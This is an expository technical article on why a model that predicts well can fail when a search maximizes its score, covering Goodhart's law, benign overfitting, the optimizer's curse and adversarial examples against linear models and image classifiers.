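# Fitting a Learned Model Versus Optimizing Against It

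## Two uses of optimization: matching data and maximizing a score

A learned model is a function that a computer fits to examples so that it can predict something people would otherwise have to measure or judge, such as how strong an alloy is or which of two answers a reader would prefer. Most of the theory of machine learning concerns how well such a model predicts on new cases of the same kind. But people often stop updating the trained model and search for the alloy or answer it scores highest. A model that predicts very well can still give bad results in this search, because the item with the top score may be one the model badly overrates. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) call it overoptimization when such a search goes so far that true quality starts to fall.

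Large neural networks can reproduce every label in their training data, including the wrong ones, and still predict well on new data. Errors of fit are often harmless for prediction, but that doesn't mean they are harmless in a search for the highest score, which uses the model differently.

### The notation, and three differences

Let x be an input and f(x) its real worth, so that f is the true function. The learned model is f̂(x; θ), where θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The training data are m pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), in which yᵢ is a possibly noisy reading of f(xᵢ). Fitting chooses θ, with a loss ℓ that measures the mismatch between output and label:

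minimize over θ: (1/m) Σ ℓ(f̂(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Searching holds θ fixed (the model is then "frozen") and chooses x:

maximize over x: f̂(x; θ)

Often the search instead adjusts a policy, a rule that produces inputs for f̂, to raise the average score of those inputs.

Fitting a model to data uses each label as a target for the model's output. If the label is 3, outputs of 1 and 5 have the same squared loss, and once every output equals its label, the loss is zero. Maximizing a score has no such stopping point, because a higher score always counts as better, whether the increase comes from a better input x or from a model that overrates x. Some scores do have a ceiling (a classifier's probability cannot exceed 1), but the ceiling may not be the right value for that x.

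Fitting also averages error over many examples, while a search needs only one input with a high score. Suppose f̂ is exact on all but one of a million inputs and overestimates that one by 1,000. Its average error is 0.001, but if true values run from 0 to 10, a search over all million inputs will always return the bad one.

The two uses also differ in where their inputs come from. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) state the usual assumption that training examples come at random from a probability distribution P, and that the test example comes independently from the same P. Test inputs therefore fall on the model's mistakes only by chance. A search instead selects inputs for their high f̂(x), and it does so partly because the model is wrong about them. If e(x) = f̂(x) − f(x) is the model's error, then f̂ =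 f + e, so an input with a very high f̂ will tend to have both a high f and a high e.

Whether an optimization is fitting or search depends on its objective, not on whether it changes weights or inputs. Reinforcement learning changes a policy's weights through trial and reward, but if the reward is the output of a frozen f̂, it is a form of search, because the weights change to produce outputs that f̂ scores highly. By contrast, training a small network to copy the outputs of a large frozen one is fitting, because the loss penalizes overshooting the large network's output as much as undershooting it.

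### Overfitting as a case of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." On one common view, ordinary overfitting is an example, because the optimizer chooses the parameters θ to improve the training score, which is only a proxy for the goal of performing well on new data.

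Fitting is also a search, over the parameters θ, which limits the contrast between fitting a model and optimizing against it. The training loss of any setting of θ equals its true average loss plus a chance error from the sample. Minimization favours settings whose chance error is negative, so the chosen setting's training loss understates its test loss. This is why people hold back test data.

The two uses still differ substantially. The training loss cannot fall below zero, and once it reaches zero, it can't distinguish among the many settings of θ that achieve this. Something else, usually a built-in preference for smooth functions, determines which one is chosen. The goal of fitting is also an average over fresh inputs, which is easy to measure with held-out data. When a search uses f̂ as the proxy, the score usually has no comparable limit, and measuring the winner's true value requires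 making the alloy or asking a person.

### Double descent and benign overfitting

Textbooks advised stopping well short of that floor. A model with too few parameters misses the pattern and one with too many fits the noise, so test error plotted against model size forms a U. Belkin and colleagues extended the plot to larger models, using 10,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. They fitted models built from N random features, in effect a two-layer network whose first layer stays at its random starting values. As N grew, test error fell and then rose to a peak at N = 10,000, where the model had just enough parameters to match every label but no predictive ability. Beyond the peak, test error fell again, to below the bottom of the U, in a pattern called double descent.

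Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues suggest in *Deep Double Descent* (2019) that effectively only one model fits the data at the peak in test error, and that forcing it to fit noisy labels ruins its overall shape. With more features, many models fit the data, and Belkin and colleagues' procedure picks the one with the smallest coefficients, which is smoother. In a toy example with ten data points, increasing the number of features from 40 to 4,000 reduced the scaled size of the coefficient vector from about 695 to about 159.

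Nakkiran and colleagues found the same curve in modern networks. They trained ResNet18 image classifiers of increasing width on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after replacing 15% of the training labels with random wrong ones. Test error peaked where the networks could barely fit the training set. A similar peak appeared when they trained a single large network for longer. In machine translation, they found model sizes for which training on 4.5 times as much data made test performance worse. Label noise made all these peaks stronger.

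The curve is less common in everyday work than its fame suggests. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), it generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models, and common practices such as early stopping tend to remove it. Parameter count may also be a poor measure of a model's complexity. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) reports evidence that bigger networks do not necessarily compute more complex functions on unseen inputs.

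Benign overfitting is the related finding that a model can match every noisy label exactly while its average error on new data stays near the best possible. Roughly, the fitted function has two parts. One part follows the pattern in the data, and the other accounts for the wrong labels. The second part is large at the mislabelled training points but close to zero almost everywhere a new input is likely to fall, so it adds little to the average error. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gets this kind of behaviour from a 150th-order polynomial with a larger penalty on higher-order terms. The polynomial describes structured data reasonably well and can also fit pure noise perfectly.

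Wilson argues that none of this needs new theory, and points to a bound that is decades old. For a predictor h and a loss confined to an interval of width Δ, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ √[(log 1/P₀(h) + log 1/δ) / 2m]

Here R̂(h) is the average loss on the m training examples, R(h) is the expected loss on new ones, and P₀(h) is the weight that someone gave h before seeing the data, higher for simpler functions. A huge model can therefore have a good guarantee if training finds a simple function. But R(h) is an average over inputs from the training distribution, so an input that turns up once in a billion draws can have an error as large as Δ without noticeably changing R(h). The sharper theorems on benign overfitting in linear models also concern average error.

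### KL divergence and best-of-n

To compare searches, researchers need a measure of how far each has moved from where it started. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p is the distribution of outputs before the search and q the distribution after it,

D(q‖p) = the average, over y drawn from q, of log [q(y)/p(y)]

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the divergence is zero when q and p are the same. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the special case of sampling from p until an output falls in some chosen set, where the divergence is minus the logarithm of that set's probability. Sampling until an output is in the top 1% therefore gives a divergence of log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

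Best-of-n, the simplest search, draws n outputs from p and keeps the one that f̂ scores highest. Many papers give its divergence from p as log n − (n−1)/n, which is about 3.6 nats for n = 100 and reaches 10 nats when n is around 60,000. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. As n grows, best-of-n returns the good answer nearly every time, and the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing. The formula is accurate when each output is so improbable that the n draws are unlikely to include the same one twice.

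### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that when a decision maker compares options using imperfect estimates and takes the one with the highest estimate, its value will on average fall short of that estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. In the paper's example, three options are all truly worth 0, and their estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the decision maker should expect the chosen option to be worth 0.85 less than estimated. With 100 such options, the highest estimate averages about 2.5, and with a million, about 4.9.

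The expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, because luck then has less influence on which option is chosen. It shrinks more slowly than the original paper reported. When the three true values are one error standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, according to a correction by Smith and Winkler (2007), rather than the 0.22 first printed. At three standard deviations apart, it is 0.07.

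If the true values of the 100 options also vary, normally around 0 with standard deviation 1, the estimates have variance 1 + 1 = 2 and standard deviation about 1.41. The highest estimate then averages 2.5 × 1.41, or about 3.5. For a normal true value X and independent normal noise Z, both centred on zero, Gao and colleagues give the expected true value as the estimate times Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)). That fraction is one half here, so the true value of the option with the highest estimate averages about 1.8.

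The search still helped, because it found an option worth 1.8, while an option picked at random is worth 0 on average. However, the option's estimated value was twice its actual value.

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy. The decision maker combines the estimates with a prior, a probability distribution for what options of this sort are worth, and ranks the options by posterior mean, which is the expected true value given all the data. In the example, this halves every estimate, so the winner's 3.5 becomes 1.8 and the disappointment disappears. This works in general because the data determine which option wins. The posterior mean already takes all the data into account, so learning that an option won adds no information and leaves its expected value unchanged. Over many such choices, the winners' true values match their forecasts on average.

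This correction depends on a correct prior and a correct account of the errors. Someone who believes that true values have a standard deviation of 2, when it is really 1, will multiply the estimate by 4/5 instead of 1/2 and expect 2.8 from a winner worth 1.8. The error sizes can also change which option should win. Under the correct prior, an estimate of 3 with an error standard deviation of 2 shrinks to 0.6, while an estimate of 1.5 with an error standard deviation of 0.5 shrinks only to 1.2 and is the better choice. The raw output of a trained network does not include this correction, and it is often least reliable far from the training data, where a strong search can end up.

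### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

The optimizer's curse is one of several ways for a proxy to fail under selection. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four:

- Regressional: selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for the noise in it, as in the optimizer's curse.
- Extremal: selection reaches a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds.
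- Causal: someone acts on the proxy, or on something connected with it, in a way that breaks its link to the goal.
- Adversarial: another agent, with aims of its own, exploits the fact that someone is selecting on the proxy.

Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional failure unavoidable, while *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of agents, describes it as the easiest to beat: "just use Bayes!" These claims are compatible because Bayes' rule corrects the chooser's estimate of the winning option but leaves the proxy inexact. Extremal failure is harder to anticipate because it is a failure of extrapolation, and data from the ordinary range may show no sign of it.

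The regressional kind, in its simple normal form, also cannot explain overoptimization. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, the expected true value always rises with the proxy, only more slowly. If true quality falls in an experiment while the proxy climbs, either the noise does not fit that form or another of the four kinds is involved. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study less well-behaved noise in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which pushing the proxy too far is useless for the goal, from a strong one, under which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how probable very large gaps between the proxy and the goal are, and average test error reveals little about the tail of that distribution.

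## A linear model that predicts well and fails under search

A linear model multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and adds up the results. It is simple enough that we can calculate both its average error on fresh data and the outcome of searching for the input with the highest score.

### When fitting noise does little harm

When a linear model has more features than training examples, many sets of weights fit every label exactly. Theorists mostly study the set with the smallest sum of squares, called the minimum-norm interpolator, which Belkin and colleagues also used. It is a natural choice because gradient descent (the usual training procedure, which lowers the loss in small steps) reaches it if all the weights start at zero, as *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) points out.

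Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this model overfits benignly. They measure its excess error, which is its average squared error on new data minus that of the best linear rule. The answer depends on how much the features vary. Choose the axes so that the features are uncorrelated, and let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be their variances. Set aside the k features with the largest variances. Two numbers, which Bartlett and colleagues call effective ranks, describe the rest:

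r_k = (Σ_{i>k} λᵢ) / λ_{k+1}

R_k = (Σ_{i>k} λᵢ)² / Σ_{i>k} λᵢ²

Both numbers equal the count of the remaining features if those features all have the same variance, and are smaller if a few of them account for most of the variance.

Let m be the number of training examples and k* the smallest k for which r_k is at least a certain constant times m. The first k* features are the strong ones, whose weights the model estimates in the ordinary way, and the others are weak. If the label noise has variance σ², it adds to the excess error an amount that is, up to constant factors,

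σ² (k*/m + m/R_{k*})

The k*/m term is the usual error from estimating k* weights from m examples. The m/R_{k*} term is the error from fitting the noise, and it is small only when the weak features greatly outnumber the training examples. If k* is more than a fixed fraction of m, the excess error stays above a fixed fraction of σ², and the overfitting is harmful. A separate term covers distortion of the signal, and it is small when the total variance of all the features, divided by the largest feature variance, is small compared with m.

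Overfitting is benign in this setting if r₀/m, k*/m and m/R_{k*} all go to zero as m grows. These conditions are hard to meet together, because the weak features must be numerous and similar in variance, yet their variances must have a small sum. With infinitely many features whose variances stay fixed as m grows, few sets of variances meet all three conditions. For variances of the form k^(−α) ln^(−β)(k+1), Bartlett and colleagues show that overfitting is benign only if α is 1 and β is greater than 1. The conditions are much easier to meet in a space of high but finite dimension. One of their examples starts with variances that fall off exponentially and adds a little independent variation in every direction. Overfitting is then benign if the dimension grows faster than m and the total added variance is small compared with m, but not exponentially small.

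At the other extreme, when there are exactly as many features as examples and the features all have the same variance, the excess error never falls below a constant. This case is the peak of the double descent curve.

### A worked example

The training set has m = 1,000 examples. Each input has one signal feature with variance 1 and 100,000 junk features with variance 0.0001 each, all normal and independent. The true function equals the signal feature, so the true weights are 1 on the signal and 0 on the junk. The label noise has variance 1.

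Here r₀ is 11, far below 1,000, while r₁ is 100,000. So k* = 1, R₁ is also 100,000, and the formula gives 1/1,000 + 1,000/100,000 = 0.011.

A direct calculation gives the same number and shows that the label noise goes into the junk weights. The minimum-norm weights are a weighted sum of the training inputs. The junk features of each training input have a squared length of about 100,000 × 0.0001 = 10, and the junk features of any two inputs are nearly perpendicular. Suppose label i is wrong by εᵢ. The model can fit this error by adding εᵢ/10 times the junk features of input i to its junk weights. That changes the prediction at input i by (εᵢ/10) × 10 = εᵢ and hardly changes the prediction at any other input.

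Over 1,000 examples, these additions have a total squared length of about 1,000 × (1/10)² × 10 = 100, so the junk weights form a vector of length 10. The signal weight is about 1,000/1,010, or 0.99.

A new input's junk features are unrelated to those of the training inputs. Multiplying them by the junk weights gives 100,000 tiny contributions of either sign, which mostly cancel, leaving an error with variance 0.0001 × 100 = 0.01. The error in the signal weight adds about 0.001, for a total of 0.011. Although the interpolator has memorized 1,000 noise values, its mean squared error on new labels is 1.011, compared with a best possible error of 1.

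With the model fixed, we now search for the input it scores highest. A linear score has no upper limit, so we restrict the search to inputs of typical length, √11 ≈ 3.32. Among these, the highest-scoring input points in the same direction as the model's weights. The weight vector has length √(0.99² + 10²) ≈ 10.05, so the model predicts 3.32 × 10.05, or about 33. The input's true value is its signal feature, which is only 3.32 × 0.99/10.05, or about 0.33.

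An input with all its length in the signal feature would have had a value of 3.32. The search therefore found an input with a tenth of that value, and the model's score for it was 100 times too high.

Each feature of the chosen input looks normal on its own. The junk features have a typical size of about 0.0104, roughly one standard deviation. They are unusual only in how they line up with the junk weights. Along the direction of those weights, the data have a standard deviation of 0.01, and the chosen input lies 3.3 from the centre, or 330 standard deviations out. This direction is essentially the sum of the training inputs, each weighted by the noise in its own label, and it is the only direction in which the memorized noise adds up instead of cancelling.

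Best-of-1,000 sampling from the data distribution does no harm on the same model. The scores have a standard deviation of almost exactly 1, so the winner's score averages about 3.2. Its true value also averages about 3.2, because the signal feature accounts for 99% of the variance in the scores, so a random input with a high score nearly always has a strong signal.

Drawing more samples would not change this. When the features are normally distributed, a random input that scores 33 most likely has a signal feature of about 33. The free search behaves differently because it is limited by length rather than probability, and the junk direction adds about ten times as much to the score per unit of length as the signal feature does. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, the free search is a case of extremal failure.

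### Adversarial risk grows while test error shrinks

Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, prove that this kind of weakness is typical of benign overfitting in linear models. Their search is more limited than the one above. An adversary starts from a random input x and may add any change δ of length at most α. The standard risk is the excess error already described, and the adversarial risk is

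R_adv = average over x of the maximum, over ‖δ‖ ≤ α, of [f̂(x + δ) − f(x)]²

For a linear model, the worst change points directly along the estimated weights θ̂ or directly against them, and it moves the prediction by α‖θ̂‖. This leads to a lower and an upper bound, once one averages over the label noise and the true weights:

α²‖θ̂‖² + R_std ≤ R_adv ≤ 2(α²‖θ̂‖² + R_std)

So if two linear models have the same standard risk, the one with the longer weight vector is more exposed. Hao and Zhang show that benign overfitting makes this vector long. Its expected squared length is at least a constant times

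mσ² / Σ_{i>k*} λᵢ

In the worked example this is 1,000 × 1/10 = 100, which matches the direct calculation. The weights have to be large because the model uses features that hardly vary to reproduce label errors that vary a lot. On random inputs, the large weights multiply small, unrelated values, but an adversary can choose the values to suit the weights.

Their first theorem assumes that overfitting is benign and that σ² is large compared with the total variance of the weak features divided by m. As m grows, the standard risk then goes to 0 in probability, while the adversarial risk divided by α² goes to infinity. This holds for every α above zero, even when the true function is robust. In the example, a change of length α = 0.1 is 3% of the length of a typical input but about 10 standard deviations in the junk direction. The adversarial risk is then at least 0.01 × 101 + 0.011, or about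 1.02, roughly 90 times the standard risk.

The theorem requires label noise. Hao and Zhang point out that with noiseless labels, the interpolator is the projection of the true weights onto the space that the training inputs span. This projection cannot be longer than the true weights, so the model stays robust. In the worked example, removing the noise cuts the length of the junk weights from 10 to about 0.1. The free search then returns an input worth about 3.30, almost the maximum of 3.32. Both cases have the same number of features, so the damage comes from memorizing noise, not from the size of the model.

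It is uncertain how much of this carries over to neural networks. Hao and Zhang prove a parallel result for two-layer networks in the "lazy" regime, where a network is so wide that its weights barely move in training and it behaves like a linear function of them. Their proof makes the idealized assumption that the width grows faster than the square of the input dimension. Bartlett and colleagues say that their theorem does not directly apply even in the lazy regime, because the features there are not built from independent components. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* shows that even in linear regression, whether overfitting is benign can depend on whether the data are normally distributed, if the interpolator minimizes the sum of absolute weights.

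### Similar test errors, different search results

Ridge regression, a common way to keep weights small, minimizes the sum of squared training errors plus a penalty constant times ‖θ‖². In the worked example, a penalty constant of 90 lowers the signal weight to 1,000/1,100, or about 0.91, and the length of the junk weights to about 1. The excess test error is about 0.009, close to the interpolator's 0.011. But the input found by search now has a true value of about 2.2, compared with 0.33 for the interpolator.

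The table gives the same calculation for four penalties. In each case, the search may choose any input of length 3.32.

| Penalty constant | Signal weight | Length of junk weights | Excess test error | Predicted worth of searched input | True worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (interpolator) | 0.99 | 10 | 0.011 | 33 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 3.3 | 0.003 | 11.5 | 0.93 |
| 90 | 0.91 | 1.0 | 0.009 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
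| 990 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 1.7 | 3.2 |

Tuning the penalty on held-out data would give a value near 20, where test error is lowest, but that value is a poor choice for searching. A penalty of 990 makes test error more than 80 times higher, yet the search then finds an input worth 3.2, close to the best available.

The two measures give different results because they are sensitive to different mistakes. Halving the signal weight greatly increases prediction error, since the signal feature varies a great deal. It has little effect on a search, which depends only on the direction of the weight vector. The heavily penalized model gets the scale of its predictions wrong, and its prediction is too low even for the input that the search finds, but the direction of its weight vector is nearly right.

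This may seem to conflict with a second theorem by Hao and Zhang, which describes a trade-off for ridge regression. Under its conditions, for every penalty above zero,

R_std(ridge) / [‖θ‖² R_std(interpolator)] + R_adv(ridge)/α² → ∞

as m grows. Either the ridge model's standard risk becomes far worse than the interpolator's, or its adversarial risk explodes. In the example with a penalty of 90, the ratio of standard risks is about 0.8 and the squared length of the weights is about 1.8, so neither has happened.

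The theorem also requires the variances of the features and the true weights on them to fall off slowly, so that some of the real signal sits in fairly weak features. Any penalty strong enough to remove the memorized noise then removes some of the signal too. The example does not meet this condition. Its whole signal sits in one feature whose variance is 10,000 times that of any junk feature, so a penalty can suppress the junk and leave the signal almost intact.

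Hao and Zhang themselves note that if the variances or the true weights fall off quickly, one can keep a few important features, discard the rest and get a model that is both accurate and robust. They add that in practice people seldom know enough about the variances to choose the cutoff. The trade-off also involves speed, since a robust ridge model may still have a standard risk that goes to zero, but more slowly than the interpolator's.

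### What test error guarantees about a search

Test error does limit the error under some searches. Let p(x) be the density of inputs in the training distribution, q(x) the density of the inputs that a search returns, and e(x) the model's error, as before. Then

∫ q(x) e(x)² dx = ∫ [q(x)/p(x)] p(x) e(x)² dx ≤ max over x of [q(x)/p(x)] × ∫ p(x) e(x)² dx

The left side is the average squared error on the inputs the search returns. The last integral is the test error without the noise in the test labels. The density ratio q(x)/p(x) is how many times more likely an input is under the search than in training. The average squared error under the search is therefore at most the largest density ratio times this test error.

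For best-of-n, the ratio is at most n. The winner can land in a given region only if at least one of the n draws lands there, and the chance of that is at most n times the region's probability under p. The interpolator in the example therefore has an average squared error of at most 1,000 × 0.011 = 11 under best-of-1,000, or 3.3 in root-mean-square terms.

The actual figure is below 0.2. The bound is loose here because the model's errors are spread evenly over ordinary inputs and are nearly unrelated to which one wins. It is much tighter when the errors are rare and large. Suppose a model is exact on 999 inputs in 1,000 and overrates the remaining one enough to rank it above all the others. A sample of 1,000 contains at least one such input with probability 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%, and best-of-1,000 then selects one. The winner's average squared error is about 630 times the test error,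 compared with a bound of 1,000 times.

The bound requires a lower test error as the number of candidates grows. Guaranteeing a root-mean-square error of at most 0.5 under best-of-1,000 requires a test error below 0.25/1,000, or 0.00025. The same guarantee under best-of-1,000,000 needs a test error a thousand times smaller.

A free search puts all its probability on one input. When inputs vary continuously, the training distribution gives any single input a probability of zero, so the density ratio is infinite and a low test error doesn't guarantee anything about the result. In the worked example, the density along the junk direction is lower at the chosen input than at the centre by a factor of e^(330²/2), or about e^54,000, so no held-out test set would realistically include such an input by chance.

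Limiting a search's KL divergence is a weaker safeguard than limiting its density ratio. The divergence is the average log of that ratio, so it can stay small even when a few unlikely inputs become far more likely.

### Why more data can make an exact fit less robust

The results so far concern particular linear models. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, show that for a broad class of problems, no method can both match every label and resist an adversary. They assume that inputs are spread fairly evenly over a d-dimensional cube, that the true function is smooth to a degree β, and that the labels contain normal noise. The model can be any function that matches the labels, including a neural network of any design. The adversary can move each new input by a distance of up to r.

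They calculate the minimax adversarial risk, which is the risk of the best possible interpolator on the true function that is hardest for it. Up to constant factors, it is

r^(2 min(1, β)) + m^(−2β/(2β+d)) + average over x of E[largest ξᵢ² among training inputs within r of x]

where ξᵢ is the noise in label i. The first two terms apply to every method, whether or not it fits the labels exactly. The last is the extra cost of interpolation, and the reason for it is simple. At a training input, the model has to output the label, which is wrong by ξᵢ. An adversary who can move the new input onto that training input gets the full error. If several training inputs are within reach, the adversary can use the one with the largest error.

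This penalty vanishes when there is no adversary, because a model can confine the noise to narrow spikes at the training inputs and follow a good smooth estimate everywhere else. Peng and Yang use such models to show that their lower bound is attainable.

The adversary can reach roughly m r^d training inputs. Once this number rises to about one, collecting more data no longer drives the risk to zero. When it is much larger, the risk grows like log(m r^d), because the largest of many noise values increases with their number. Eventually the interpolator does worse than a model that always predicts zero. Peng and Yang call this the "curse of sample size."

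They observed it in a simulation with one-dimensional inputs between −2 and 2, noise of variance 0.5 and an adversary with a reach of 0.1. For a local polynomial fit that passes through every label, adversarial risk rose from 1.233 to 2.246 when the training set grew from 80 to 300 examples. For an ordinary local polynomial fit, which smooths over the noise, it fell from 0.191 to 0.121.

The formula accounts for these numbers quite well. The adversary can move an input anywhere in an interval of width 0.2, which contains 4 of the 80 training inputs on average, or 15 of the 300. The largest of 4 squared noise values averages about 1.2, and the largest of 15 about 2.2.

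Without an adversary, the two methods can have similar test errors. In another simulation, with 80 examples, the test error was 0.093 for the interpolating fit and 0.072 for the ordinary one. With an adversary whose reach was only 0.05, the adversarial risks were 0.827 and 0.158.

Allowing the model to miss each label by a fixed margin does not solve the problem as the number of labels, m, grows. Only the noise beyond the margin counts towards the extra cost, and Peng and Yang show that this cost becomes negligible when the margin is at least a constant times √(log m), which is about the size of the largest noise value among m labels.

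Higher dimension helps against this attack because it puts training inputs further apart. In the worked example, two training inputs are typically √22, or about 4.7, apart, so an adversary with a reach of 0.1 cannot get to any of them. The attack on the linear model instead picks up a little of the noise stored from each of the 1,000 examples at once. But more data hurts there too. With 4,000 examples, the length of the junk weights roughly doubles, the true worth of the searched input falls by about half, and the excess test error rises to about 0.04.

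Peng and Yang also trained a neural network to predict the fuel economy of cars from their weight and horsepower, using 300 cars for training and 92 for testing. Between the 30th and the 1,000th pass through the data, its median test error rose by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681. Its error against an adversary rose from 1.313 to 3.042, though the last figure is quite uncertain. The rise was smaller when the network used all the available features. The experiment is small, but it suggests that someone watching only the test error would have seen little reason to stop training early.

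### Overfitting that survives a small attack

Under other assumptions, a model can fit wrong labels and still resist an adversary. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (Chen, Cao and Gu, 2021) studies two classes of inputs centred at μ and −μ, with independent noise in each of d features and a small fraction η of wrong labels. The paper uses adversarial training, which searches for the worst change of size at most ε to each training input, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed inputs. The search takes place during training, so the model can learn from it.

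With enough features, this classifier can provably fit all the training labels, including the wrong ones, and still have a low error rate. As d grows, its error rates with and without an adversary both approach η, the fraction of wrong labels.

The theorem requires η to be below a small constant and ε to be smaller than the margin between the training classes. The dimension d must exceed both m‖μ‖² and m² log m by a large factor. The distance between the classes must also grow faster than d^(1/4), while ε stays below a fixed limit. For attacks measured by Euclidean length, the adversary's perturbation therefore becomes small relative to the distance between the classes as d grows.

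Experiments with 50 training examples, 10% wrong labels and ε = 0.1 agreed with the theory. Training error was zero throughout. When ‖μ‖ was d^0.3 or d^0.4, the error rate under attack fell steadily to 10% as d increased. When ‖μ‖ was d^0.2, this error rate fell at first and then rose.

These results are compatible with the negative ones. Peng and Yang keep the dimension fixed as the amount of data grows, while Chen and colleagues need it to exceed m². Classification also tolerates larger errors than regression, because a score can be badly wrong and still fall on the correct side of the boundary. Hao and Zhang regard the two findings as consistent because the robust classifiers require low label noise. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that overfitting during adversarial training reduced robustness in earlier work on real images. Their result therefore holds for certain data distributions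 but not in general.

Adversarial training may also change nothing if the attacks are too small. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) prove in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* that the minimum-norm interpolator is a solution of adversarial training for every attack size up to a threshold that depends on the data. In the worked example, their formula gives a threshold of about 0.03. Training against smaller attacks would produce the same interpolator, whose highest-scoring input is worth 0.33. With larger attacks, adversarial training begins to shrink the weights, much as ridge regression does.

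The guarantee for the robust classifiers also covers only changes of size up to ε. Their weights are a weighted sum of the training inputs, at least for attacks measured by Euclidean length. The theorem requires d to be many times larger than m‖μ‖², and in that case most of the sum's length comes from noise in the features and only a small part lies along μ. A search over all inputs of a given length would therefore still return one that is mostly noise.

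## Image classifiers and inputs chosen to fool them

An image classifier takes the colour values of an image's pixels and returns one score for each class, such as "cat" or "truck". It labels the image with the highest-scoring class, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The usual search against a classifier starts from a photograph that it labels correctly and looks for a small change that causes it to mislabel the photograph. This search stays much closer to real data than the free search over the linear model, yet it nearly always succeeds against a network trained in the ordinary way.

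### The same gradient, for weights and for pixels

The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss changes as each variable changes, so a small step against the gradient lowers the loss. Training takes the gradient with respect to the weights θ and averages it over many images:

θ ← θ − s × average over i of ∇_θ ℓ(f̂(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

where s is a small step size. An attack holds the weights fixed, takes the gradient with respect to the pixels of one image, and steps along it so that the loss rises:

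x ← x + s × ∇ₓ ℓ(f̂(x; θ), y)

After each step, the attacker trims the change so that no pixel differs from its original value by more than a limit ε. Researchers call this method projected gradient descent (PGD), although it increases the loss instead of decreasing it.

Nicholas Carlini says in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* that "if you can train your model, you can attack your model." Training by gradient descent requires a loss that a computer can differentiate, and the same software can then compute the gradient with respect to the pixels. By contrast, nobody can run gradient descent on a compiled C++ program to find its bugs. In Carlini's example, a leading classifier recognizes a tabby cat with 88% confidence. After a change that people can hardly see, it labels the altered picture "guacamole" with 99% confidence.

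The attacker also has an easier problem than the trainer. Training a classifier on CIFAR-10 means finding one set of weights that works for 50,000 images, while an attacker only has to change the classifier's output for one image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels gives the attacker 150,528 values to adjust.

### The linear explanation

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that deep networks can be fooled by inputs chosen for that purpose. They found these adversarial inputs with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimizer that was slow for this task. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, people could not tell the altered images from the originals.

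*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that networks are vulnerable to inputs chosen to fool them because they behave too much like linear functions. Early explanations had instead blamed overfitting and extreme nonlinearity. On that view, a network's function is so contorted that tiny pockets of inputs it misclassifies lie beside inputs it classifies correctly.

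Suppose a linear model gives an image x of n pixels the score w·x. Adding a change δ to the image moves the score by w·δ. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the score rises most when each element of δ is ε times the sign of the corresponding weight. The score then rises by εmn, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. For fixed ε and m, this increase grows in proportion to the number of pixels.

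Suppose an image has 150,528 values between 0 and 1, each with a weight of size 0.01 in the classifier's score. Each value is changed by 1/255, the smallest step in an 8-bit image. If the sign of each change matches the sign of its weight, the score rises by 150,528 × 0.01/255, or about 5.9. If the score is the logarithm of the odds between two classes, this multiplies the odds by more than 360. If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically moves by √150,528 × 0.01/255, or about 0.015. The matched change moves the score about 388 times as far as the random one, a ratio equal to the square root of the number of values.

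Trying many random changes barely narrows this gap. The best of a million random sign patterns would move the score by about 4.9 × 0.015, or 0.07, while a single gradient calculation finds the change that moves it by 5.9. A classifier can therefore be very stable under random noise and still be easy to attack.

For a network, Goodfellow and colleagues replace the weights with the gradient on the pixels and take one step:

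δ = ε × sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f̂(x; θ), y))

They call this the fast gradient sign method. A simple linear classifier that distinguishes 3s and 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on the original MNIST digits and 99% on digits altered with ε = 0.25, which people can still read. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Training on images with random noise of the same maximum size made almost no difference, and error rates under attack were still 86% to 90%. Averaging the outputs of twelve networks didn't help either, as the error rate was 91.1% when the attack targeted the whole group.

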